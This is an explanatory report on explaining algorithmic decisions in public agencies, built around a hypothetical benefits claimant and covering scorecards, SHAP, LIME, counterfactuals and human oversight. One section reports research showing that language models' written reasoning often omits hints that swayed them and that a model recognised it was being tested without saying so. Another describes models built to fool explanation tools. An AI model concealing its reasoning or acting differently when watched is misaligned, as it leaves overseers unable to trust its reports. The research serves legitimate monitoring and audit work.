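Market forecasts are even weaker evidence. Research firms have predicted that sales of "explainable AI" will grow by around 20% a year, but they sell their reports to companies that hope to enter that market. The category also mixes tools for debugging models with tools that banks and hospitals use. Growth in total sales would not show that any public body had chosen a supplier because its model was easier to explain.

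Consumer credit is the clearest example of a market that supplies explanations. American lenders must tell people the main reasons for refusing them credit, so companies that sell credit scores provide short reason codes with each score. A government agency that must give claimants only the facts and legal grounds for a decision doesn't need such explanations, so its suppliers have little reason to build them.

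## What technical explanations can and cannot show

Even if Walsh's agency has full access to its model, because it built the model or negotiated a good contract, it still has to explain a score of 83 in a way a person can use. If the model is simple enough to read, the calculation can serve as the explanation. But several hundred decision trees scored Walsh, so the agency needs separate software to estimate an explanation, and two such programs can explain the same score differently.

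### Models that people can read

Developers make a points scorecard by sorting each input into a few bands, fitting a weight for each band to past cases and rounding the weights to whole numbers. With the scorecard described earlier, Walsh could check her score on paper (20 + 45 + 9 + 9 = 83). Her caseworker could see that more than half the total, the 45 points for an undeclared employer, depends on one line of tax data, and could phone the hotel to check it.

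The points describe past cases and don't show causes. A move adds 9 points because investigators found more overpayments in claims with a move, other things being equal, not because moving makes people hide income. A scorecard is also crude. This one adds the same 9 points for a fourth move as for the first, and it cannot limit those points to claims that also have a second employer.

The explainable boosting machine is more flexible, but people can still read it. It gives each input its own curve instead of a fixed number of points, and adds up the results:

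$$g(\mathrm{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

For Walsh's agency, the terms would mean the following.

- $y$ is 1 if an investigator would find an overpayment and 0 if not, so $\mathrm{E}[y]$ is the probability $p$ of finding one.
- $g$ converts that probability into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, a scale on which separate contributions can be added.
- $\beta_0$ is a starting value that is the same for everyone.
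- $f_j(x_j)$ is the contribution of one input, read off its curve.
- $f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$ is the extra contribution of two inputs in combination. Developers usually allow only a few such pairs.

The software fits the curves by cycling through the inputs many times. At each step, it fits a very small decision tree to one input to correct a little of the remaining error. It then merges all the trees for each input into one curve.

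Suppose the starting value is −2, two employers add 2.4, two moves add 0.8 and the combination adds another 0.4. Walsh's total is 1.6, which converts to a probability of 83%. With one employer, which adds nothing, her total would be −1.2 and her probability 23%.

These contributions are exact, because the model has no other workings. An auditor can plot every curve and look for odd ones, such as a sudden jump at a particular age. But a model with two hundred inputs has two hundred curves, which is a lot to review. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as the number of employers and the number of payslips, fitting may assign the effect to either one, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the information is unimportant.

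### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, can explain a score from any model. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperated. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between a person's score and a reference score. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

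where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the software uses only the inputs in $S$ from the person's record. The square bracket is what input $i$ adds to that group. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is an average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

The model used on Walsh's claim has two hundred inputs, but two are enough to show the calculation: the number of employers and the number of moves. The reference claimant in this example has one employer and no moves. The software runs the model on four versions of the claim, taking each of the two values from either Walsh's record or the reference claimant.

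| Taken from Walsh's record | Employers | Moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Employers only | 2 | 0 | 63 |
| Moves only | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 83 |

If the software adds the employers first, they raise the score from 23 to 63. If it adds them after the moves, they raise it from 33 to 83. SHAP averages the two, and does the same for the moves:

$$\phi_{\text{employers}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(63-23)+(83-33)\bigr] = 45$$

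$$\phi_{\text{moves}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(33-23)+(83-63)\bigr] = 15$$

The shares add up to 60, which is exactly the gap between 83 and 23.

On their own, two employers add 40 points and two moves add 10. Together they add 60, so 10 points come only from the combination. SHAP gives half of these 10 points to each input. A caseworker who reads "employers 45, moves 15" can't tell that some of the points came from the combination.

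The result also depends on the reference case used for comparison. Suppose the agency compares Walsh with a typical seasonal worker, who has one employer but, like Walsh, moves twice. The reference score is then 33, and all 50 remaining points are attributed to the employers and none to the moves. The model and the claim are the same, and both calculations are correct.

The software also needs values for the inputs it leaves out. It can take them from randomly chosen claimants, or only from claimants who resemble Walsh on the inputs it keeps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only if the inputs are statistically independent. Inputs in benefit records rarely are, since people who move for seasonal work probably also have more employers. Sarpong and Commey surveyed 105 works and concluded that every method of this kind depends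 on such assumptions, and that anyone who reports a result should state them.

SHAP suits developers and auditors best. They can average the size of the shares over thousands of claims to see which inputs the model relies on, then examine any that seem strange. Caseworkers can reasonably use the shares to decide what to check first. But SHAP cannot show that the number of employers is wrong, because it only measures the effect of the value the model receives, which is 2.

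### Changing the record to see what happens

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the complex model with a simple one that is roughly right near a single case. The software makes many slightly altered copies of Walsh's record, gets the black-box model to score each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a short additive formula to those scores. In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

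$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,\bigl[f(x') - g(x')\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black-box model, $x'$ is an altered copy, $\pi_x(x')$ is its closeness to Walsh's record $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for using many inputs. The result might be that, for claims like Walsh's, a second employer adds about 48 points and each move adds about 9.

LIME shows how the score responds to changes near one record, which is useful to a developer who wants to know why a particular claim scored oddly. The person running it has to choose how wide a neighbourhood around the record to use. If it is too wide, LIME's simple formula fits badly, and if it is too narrow, the results may be unstable.

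A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the record that would have led to a different outcome. It suits the claimant best, because it needs no mathematics. Suppose the agency investigated every claim that scored 80 or more that month. Three statements could all be true of its model:

- If Walsh had reported $60 more income a fortnight, she would have scored 79.
- If she had moved once instead of twice, she would have scored 74.
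- If her record had listed one employer, she would have scored 33.

Any of these changes would have kept her file closed. Software that looks for the smallest change might well choose the first, which would be useless to Walsh because she reported her income correctly. She can't undo a move either. Only the last statement would lead her to the mistake.

Whether $60 is a smaller change than a house move depends on how the developers measure distance, and there are usually many counterfactuals to choose from. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports finding more than 100 for each person in a German credit dataset with twenty inputs, with a common type of black-box model.

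An explanation can also identify facts that made no difference to the outcome. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) calls this a semi-factual explanation. For example, an agency might tell a claimant that the score would have been 83 whatever the claimant's nationality. This would be less reassuring if the model also used postcodes and most people of that nationality lived in the same few districts, because postcode could then act as a proxy for nationality.

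| Method | Question it helps with | Audience it suits best | What can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | How did the points add up? | Everyone, including the claimant | Nothing, once the model is fixed |
| Explainable boosting machine | What did each input contribute, and how does that vary with its value? | Auditors and trained officials | Nothing, once the model is fixed |
| SHAP | How much of the gap from a reference score belongs to each input? | Developers and auditors | The reference, and how the software fills in missing inputs |
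| LIME | How does the score respond to changes near this record? | Developers | The size of the neighbourhood, and how the software alters the record |
| Counterfactual | What change would have led to a different outcome? | Claimants | How developers measure distance, and which change the agency reports |

### One score, several explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested how often explanation methods conflict. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation software at work, and 21 had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most of them cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the result. Almost none compared the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

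The team then applied six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset had only seven inputs for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that inputs ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other.

The methods seemed to disagree more as the number of inputs grew. They disagreed more on credit data with twenty inputs, and most on text, where every word is an input. On text, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. Explanations of a model with two hundred inputs, like the one that scored Walsh, may therefore conflict too. Images were an exception, because LIME and SHAP ranked regions of a picture in nearly the same order.

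Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to people who work with explanation methods and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A caseworker has even less basis for judging an explanation, and usually sees only one.

A credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found a milder version of the problem. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but their rankings were much less consistent, and LIME's top input came eleventh under SHAP. The ranking matters because explanations for ordinary readers tend to be short. The study also used a language model to turn the SHAP results into prose, but gave it only the top four inputs. The top five accounted for 67% of the total attribution, so the text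 would have left out at least a third of it.

The size of each input's share can be less reliable than the ranking of inputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested whether explanations of the same prediction model changed when a continuous input, such as age, was sorted into bands instead of left as a number. SHAP's figure for age changed by more than its normal sampling noise in all six planned tests, while LIME's changed that much in only two. The ranking barely changed. An agency can therefore tell Walsh that employers "mattered most" with more confidence than it can tell her that they contributed 45 points.

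Sarpong and Commey argue that when explanation methods seem to conflict, it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct, because each method measures something different. In the SHAP example, 45 and 50 were both correct, but for different references. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but to understand either number, a caseworker would need to see the reference on the screen and know why it matters. Sarpong and Commey offer researchers a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, which agencies could adapt.

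Other researchers try to reduce conflicts between explanations. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the data into regions where explanations agree, which could at least show an agency when to trust them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that different explanation methods give more similar results. But methods that agree can still be wrong, because they can miss the same things.

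Explanations also depend on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction about the same case, using 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three inputs was different, and in 8% all three were different. Repeating the SHAP calculation gave identical results each time, so the differences came from the models. In one comparison, sex was among the top three inputs for one model but not for the other, so an auditor who relied on the explanations could flag the first model and clear the second.

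Suppose Walsh's agency had two equally accurate models and picked the faster one. Both would have flagged her claim, one mainly because of the employers and the other mainly because of the moves. Each explanation would be accurate, but the one she received would depend on which model ran faster.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

Developers who are debugging a model want the most informative explanation they can get. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative setting, and they think post-hoc explanations can be useful there. They contrast this with an adversarial setting, where the two sides have opposing interests, as when an applicant wants to challenge a bank's refusal of a loan.

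1. The organisation that gives the explanation would prefer one that nobody can use against it.
2. A complex model usually has no single true reason for a result, so many explanations are defensible.
3. The organisation chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself.
4. It can therefore pick a convenient explanation without saying anything false, and the recipient can't detect this.

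In one example, four explanation methods applied to the same person's result from the same model attributed it to noticeably different inputs. In another, a model trained to detect breast cancer was 96% accurate, while the same kind of model trained on random labels learned nothing. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart, so a plausible list of factors is not evidence that a model works.

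A benefits agency is supposed to pay people what the law provides, so its interests should conflict with Walsh's less than a bank's would. But once it has demanded $1,900 from her, it will probably want to defend the demand. A supplier that hopes to keep its contract also has an interest in explanations that make the model look sensible.

Some organisations might deliberately design models to mislead explanation tools. Slack and colleagues showed this is possible by building models that decided real cases on race or gender alone, but did not discriminate on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP use to probe a model. In the test on criminal defendants, LIME ranked an irrelevant input above race for every defendant. With the simplest version of the method, SHAP did not rank race first for 84% of them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

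A simpler way for an auditor to guard against this trick is to compare the model's results for real people in each racial group. The model still has to treat these people differently by race, or the deception would be pointless, so the comparison can expose the difference. Bordt and colleagues likewise conclude that examiners usually learn more from testing decisions than from testing explanations. They add that if society isn't willing to give the operator of a black-box model any discretion, it should require an interpretable or otherwise constrained model instead.

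The argument is convincing when the agency chooses the explanation after a dispute begins. A regulator could remove much of the agency's discretion by fixing the explanation method, the reference group and the number of factors in advance. The agency would still choose the model, and that choice can change the explanation.

A regulator could also make counterfactuals harder to abuse by letting Walsh choose the change. The EU court did not decide which changes an agency must report. Walsh might ask what her score would have been if the hotel had been counted once, and an auditor with access to the model could confirm the answer. She would first need to see her own data to know what to ask.

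### What language models write about their own reasoning

The model that drafted Walsh's letter raises a different problem, because it can produce an explanation of itself. If the caseworker asked why the letter did not mention two employers, the model might answer that it had kept the letter short for clarity. That answer is new text, generated the same way as the letter, and not a record of what happened during the drafting.

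Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence than an account produced afterward, because the written steps can influence the answer. But they may leave out something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

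Those models are now old, but newer ones may be harder to check in this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

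An agency can run a version of the hint test on its own drafting model. It could add the claimant's nationality to each of 100 old files, leave everything else the same, and compare the letters the model drafts with and without it. If the letters became harsher and the written reasoning never mentioned nationality, the agency would know it could not rely on that reasoning to detect bias.

Researchers can also look inside the model. A language model's intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate them into text. One copy of the model turns the activations into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards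 the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry much of the same information.

The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable. The researchers found that the descriptions still became more informative as training went on, and they used other methods to check particular findings. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model had detected that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

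Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic uses tools that do this in monitoring its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team also moved away from full reverse-engineering, as Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

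Most agencies couldn't use these tools yet even if they were reliable. The tools need access to the model's activations, which suppliers normally don't share when they run the model on their own computers. An agency that runs an open model could try the tools, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for some popular open models. The agency might learn why the drafting model left something out of Walsh's letter, but not whether she owes any money.

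### From a list of factors to legal reasons

SHAP might show that the employers contributed 45 points to Walsh's score. No formula converts those points into a legal reason for the debt, because they reflect how often investigators found overpayments in similar claims, and the provision that sets her payment doesn't mention similar claims.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, therefore propose checking the agency's explanation against the law instead of against the model. They tried this on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, in which counties must send people a notice giving the legal basis for a decision. A language model translates the programme's regulations into logical rules, each linked to its source, and also translates the reasoning in the notice. A separate program called a solver then checks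 whether the rules, the facts of the case and the stated outcome can all be true together.

One of their cases involved a man in San Diego County who lived alone. The notice ended his benefits because his gross income was over the limit for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41 ($728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits), and the researchers entered a limit of $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the law. When they changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and traced it to the income rule.

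The test used 50 cases taken from appeal decisions, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed. The system classified almost 98% correctly. It was less good at identifying the relevant provision, scoring between 0.51 for income cases and 0.83 for citizenship cases on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly named provisions.

The test was fairly easy, because the researchers created every faulty explanation by reversing the outcome. Agencies seldom make errors of that kind, such as approving a claim because the applicant earns too much, and are more likely to apply the wrong limit or get a fact wrong. The San Diego hearing record contains two limits for a single person, the ordinary one of $1,354 and the higher one of $2,082 for people with a special eligibility status. The man's income exceeded both. If it had been $1,800, the same notice would have been right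 under one limit and wrong under the other, and the solver's answer would have depended on which limit somebody had entered.

A contradiction shows only that the explanation does not justify the decision, which might still be correct on other grounds. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that the rules can't capture everything in welfare law, since some of it depends on discretion and vague standards. The approach is still practical because it works whether a model, a set of rules or an official produced the decision, and an agency could run the check before it sends a letter.

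The solver would not have helped Walsh, even if her letter had named the second employer, the sum and the provision. It would have taken the facts from the agency's file, which lists two employers, and classified the letter as consistent with the law. It would have flagged the letter only if somebody had already corrected the file.

Prajescu and Confalonieri favour software that represents a legal dispute as competing arguments. One structure they describe has a rule for each side and a third rule that decides which prevails. In Walsh's case, the agency's rule would be that income from an undeclared employer reduces the payment. Her rule would be that two records of the same job count as one, and the third rule would give hers priority. The dispute would then depend on whether the two company names belong to one hotel, which a caseworker could check by phone. Prajescu and Confalonieri list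 testing such systems in real courts among the work still to be done.

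## How much accuracy a simpler model gives up

Walsh's agency could avoid the problems of post-hoc explanation by scoring claims with a model that people can read. Those who prefer a black-box model usually make an argument like this one.

1. Complex models predict better than simple ones.
2. The improvement is large enough to matter to the public.
3. No readable model can match it.
4. Therefore a public body is justified in using a model that nobody can follow.

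A black box here is a model too complex to follow, since keeping a model secret doesn't make it more accurate.

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, makes the claim that no readable model can match a black box more precise. Let $L(h)$ be the error of a model $h$, let $h^*$ be the best model available, and let $\epsilon$ be an amount of extra error small enough to ignore. The accurate models are then

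$$\mathcal{H}_A = \{h : L(h) \le L(h^*) + \epsilon\}$$

and readability costs accuracy only if this set contains no readable model. Somebody has to choose $\epsilon$, so whether there is a trade-off depends partly on how much an extra mistake matters.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin's claim is mainly about tables of meaningful inputs, such as age or number of employers, the kind of data a benefits agency holds. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. On such data, this method or a short list of rules is often about as accurate as a neural network or hundreds of decision trees combined.

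Readability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from records that included cable accounts from the 1890s and dispatchers' free-text notes. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models, noticing faults in the data and correcting them. Similarly, someone reading a scorecard at Walsh's agency might wonder why an undeclared employer counts for so much and discover the duplicated tax records.

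Rudin's method for building short rule lists puts an explicit price on complexity. The software looks for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of past cases misclassified}}{\text{number of past cases}} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

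The best-known example is COMPAS, the risk tool in the Loomis case. It uses 137 questions, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate. They also asked 400 people online to predict from short descriptions whether real defendants would reoffend. These people were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Rudin reports that three rules match COMPAS's accuracy on data from the same Florida county as those defendants. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

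These comparisons are weaker evidence against complex machine learning than they seem, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparisons show that a secret tool with a long questionnaire was no more accurate than a very short formula, but a modern learned model might have beaten both.

The long questionnaire also gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If they enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. With 200 inputs, as in Walsh's case, the figure would be 87%. Most single errors would barely change a score, but the one in Walsh's record changed hers substantially.

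### College admissions in Denmark

Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off on a national scale in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*. Danish universities rank applicants by their average high school grade, and applicants can also ask staff to rank them separately. Between 25% and 30% of students drop out. The team trained models to predict who would complete a degree, using data on about 377,000 students from 2006 to 2016, and tested them on 47,404 students from 2017. The main models used only school grades and the programme the student had entered.

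The team compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen student who graduated above a randomly chosen student who did not. Random ranking would score 50%. The most complex model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with 26 million parameters. It scored 69.6%, and logistic regression scored 68.5%. Ranking students by grade average and study programme alone scored up to 64.6%.

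The team also simulated a real policy, a 10% cut in university places, by rejecting the lowest-ranked tenth of students in each programme. All of these students had been admitted, so the team knew which of them graduated.

| Ranking method | AUC | Graduates among the 4,025 rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 69.6% | 1,768 | 43.9% |
| LSTM, an older neural network for sequences | 67.4% | 1,863 | 46.3% |
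| Gradient-boosted trees | 68.5% | 1,890 | 47.0% |
| Logistic regression | 68.5% | 1,904 | 47.3% |
| Current practice | Up to 64.6% for grades and programme | 2,281 | 56.7% |

Replacing current practice with logistic regression would have spared 377 future graduates from rejection, and the transformer would have spared another 136. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from using any machine learning model at all. They believe an agency could use logistic regression in compliance with the EU's AI Act but are unsure about a transformer. The gradient-boosted trees, probably the closest to the model that scored Walsh, had the same AUC as logistic regression and wrongly rejected only 14 fewer students out of 4,025.

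The team estimates that the transformer would still bring the government $31 million a year more in tax than logistic regression, which would itself bring in an extra $86 million. The team assumes that each additional graduate pays about $230,000 more in tax and that the new rankings would not change which programmes students end up in.

Even the simple model is less transparent than the grade average it would replace. Its inputs include the student's average grade in each separate course, so it has far too many weights for anyone to keep in mind. Applicants can understand a grade average and judge their chances from it. They would find that harder with a model, and some might choose school courses to raise their scores. The results also cover only students whom universities had already admitted, in a country with unusually complete records.

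### The cases an agency selects

Overall accuracy can hide differences that matter to an agency with limited staff. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of black-box model with four readable ones on two policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could tutor them. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. The school and the assessors could each reach only 25% of cases.

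For both students and houses, the best black box was correct in about 89% of all cases and the best readable model in about 88%. Among the 25% of cases that each model ranked highest, the best models of both kinds were correct for 77% of students. For houses, the best black box was correct for 85% and the best readable model for 78%.

Overall accuracy gave a different result because it counts every house equally, including the many cheap ones that any model gets right. The team's baseline, a dummy model, was 75% accurate on houses, but only 20% of its top quarter were correct. The seven-point gap is probably at the upper end, because the black box led by only three points on a related measure, the share of all the expensive houses that a model found.

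There is a simple relation between the two measures when a model flags exactly the cases an agency can check. Each time a better model replaces a wrong selection with a right one, it removes two errors, since it no longer flags the innocent case and no longer misses the guilty one. If the agency checks $K$ of $N$ cases, a gain of $\Delta a$ in overall accuracy therefore becomes a gain among the selected cases of

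$$\Delta p = \frac{N}{2K}\,\Delta a$$

The gain doubles when the agency checks a quarter of its cases and is fifty times as large when it checks one in a hundred.

Suppose a benefits agency pays 100,000 claims, 5,000 of which contain an overpayment, and can check 1,000. Suppose also that its selections succeed at the same rates as the Danish ones, which were 43.3% for current practice, 52.7% for the readable model and 56.1% for the black box.

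| Method | Overpayments found | People investigated for nothing | Overpayments missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 433 | 567 | 4,567 | 94.87% |
| Readable model | 527 | 473 | 4,473 | 95.05% |
| Black box | 561 | 439 | 4,439 | 95.12% |

The black box finds 34 more overpayments than the readable model and leads to 34 fewer pointless investigations. A supplier who quoted only the last column would make the three methods look identical, and a program that flagged nobody would score 95% on that measure.

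Whether that gain is enough depends on the stakes. If the average overpayment is $1,900, like the one the agency thought it had found in Walsh's claim, the 34 extra cases are worth $64,600, which might not cover the cost of testing and monitoring a more complicated model. The same proportional gain in Denmark was worth millions because each case was worth much more. An agency should also put a value on the 34 people spared an investigation, which can be frightening even when it finds nothing.

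Fazelpour points out that a more accurate model does not necessarily lead to more accurate decisions, because people and procedures come between the model's output and the decision. The argument for black boxes also assumes that it does. In the example, the readable model would match the black box if its readability helped caseworkers clear 34 more of its 473 wrong selections (about 7%) before an investigation began.

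### Whether users understood the readable models better

Bell and colleagues also tested whether readable models are in fact easier to understand. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate, and showed each of them one black box and one readable model. There were four versions:

- a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with a ranking of its most important inputs
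- the same random forest with a SHAP explanation of the individual case
- a linear regression with its formula
- a single decision tree with its diagram.

Participants had to predict how the model would classify a particular student or house. They also had to name the input that most affected its classifications overall and rate how well they understood the model.

The readable models made no statistically significant difference to people's average performance on either task, and people rated them as more confusing. Many people who saw the decision tree picked the input at the top of the diagram as the most important, although the instructions showed that it wasn't. Bell and colleagues suspect that the additional information overloaded people. About a third of the responses came from participants who said the system confused them.

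This is good evidence that giving busy staff a formula or a diagram will not make them understand a model, but weaker evidence that readability is useless. Nothing was at stake for the participants, some of them misread the question about the most important input, and everyone saw a general ranking of inputs, so even the plain black box came with some explanation. Predicting a model's output is also different from noticing that an input is wrong, which Walsh needed her caseworker to do. The experiment did not test trained auditors, who can read a scorecard once and find a bad rule on behalf of every claimant.

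### Why the gap is usually small

François Candelon and colleagues compared black-box and explainable models on nearly 100 datasets. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) reports that they could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy 70% of the time. In the detailed results, however, the best black-box model beat the best explainable one on 62 of 90 datasets (69%). The two figures are consistent only if the 70% includes cases where the explainable model was slightly less accurate.

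Most of the losses were small, but on a few datasets the black box was much more accurate. The researchers limited readable models to about seven elements, such as rules or inputs, which is stricter than most agencies would need. However, they left out gradient-boosted trees, which were the most accurate models in Bell's housing data.

Noise explains much of this pattern. An outcome is noisy when people with identical records can end up differently, as when one of two students with the same grades falls ill and drops out. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why noise favours simple models:

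1. Noise makes complex models fit accidents in the past data, so they do worse on new cases.
2. Developers respond by restricting how complex the model can be.
3. Among the models that remain, many are about equally accurate.
4. When there are many good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

The last step assumes that simple models can approximate complex ones fairly well on the problem in question. *Falling Trees* (2026), which proposes a readable model for ranking risks, cites proofs that competitive simple models exist for noisy tables of data. The Danish results also suggest that noise limits accuracy, since a more complex model cannot recover information that the records don't contain. Even when the researchers added students' applications, parents' income and much else, no model exceeded an AUC of 70.5%.

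An agency may still fail to find a good simple model, even when one exists. Rudin accepts that building one can take more computation and expertise than training a black box, and that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Comparing a carefully tuned black box with a hastily built scorecard will show a gap in accuracy, but that gap is weak evidence of how well a readable model could perform.

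Rudin has proposed two rules to make developers try readable models. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. The ban would cause disputes over what "equally well" means, since the models in Bell's housing data were nearly equal on one measure but not on another. The reporting rule is easier to apply and would give an agency most of what it needs to choose a model, as long as the report includes accuracy on the cases the agency would select.

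### Text, images and language models

Almost all the evidence for simple models comes from data in tables. Photographs and text contain far less of what Rudin calls noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a model that captures more detail keeps improving instead of fitting chance patterns. Rudin writes that enormously complex neural networks now dominate work on both images and text. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* lists face recognition, medical images and generative AI among the uses where a black box may be the only feasible option.

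Language models provide the clearest examples of tasks at which no readable model can match a black box. The readable alternative to the model that drafted Walsh's letter is a template with blanks for the sum, the dates and the legal provision. A template can state reasons, but it can't summarise a two-hundred-page file or answer a question that nobody anticipated. An agency can't make the language model itself readable either, because researchers still can't fully explain how such models work.

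That still doesn't mean the agency may use a language model for every task. New York's MyCity chatbot wrote far more fluently than a template could, but it gave employers wrong advice about tips. A transformer's success with language also doesn't carry over to scoring people from tables of data, as its small lead in Denmark shows.

Some systems combine structured data with text. An agency might have a language model read caseworkers' notes and record whether each file mentions a second job, then use that answer as one item in a scorecard. Anyone could check the scorecard's arithmetic, but not how the model reached its answer. The agency would need to compare a sample of the model's answers with the original notes, and let claimants see and correct the answers in their files like any other entry.

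## Whether explanations help officials and citizens

The caseworker's screen listed Walsh's two employers as the top factor, and that entry contained the mistake. The caseworker read the list and still concluded that Walsh had hidden a job. Readable models and post-hoc explanations protect claimants only if somebody uses them to notice errors, and researchers have tested how often people do.

### What makes human oversight meaningful

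Human oversight of a model is meaningful when the person reviewing an output has the authority to change it, the time to look into the case, information that does not come from the model, and the skill to judge that information. Walsh's caseworker was short of time and looked only at what the software listed.

Most rules are vaguer. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, though they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Several recommend explanations as the way to give reviewers that understanding.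 They assume roughly this sequence:

1. The explanation shows the official what the model relied on.
2. The official compares this with what they know about the case.
3. The official notices that a factor is wrong or irrelevant.
4. The official rejects the output.

In Walsh's case the sequence broke down at the comparison, because the caseworker knew nothing about her jobs except what the tax data contained.

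### Automation bias and selective reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system without enough independent checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore useful advice from an automated system, often after seeing the system make a mistake.

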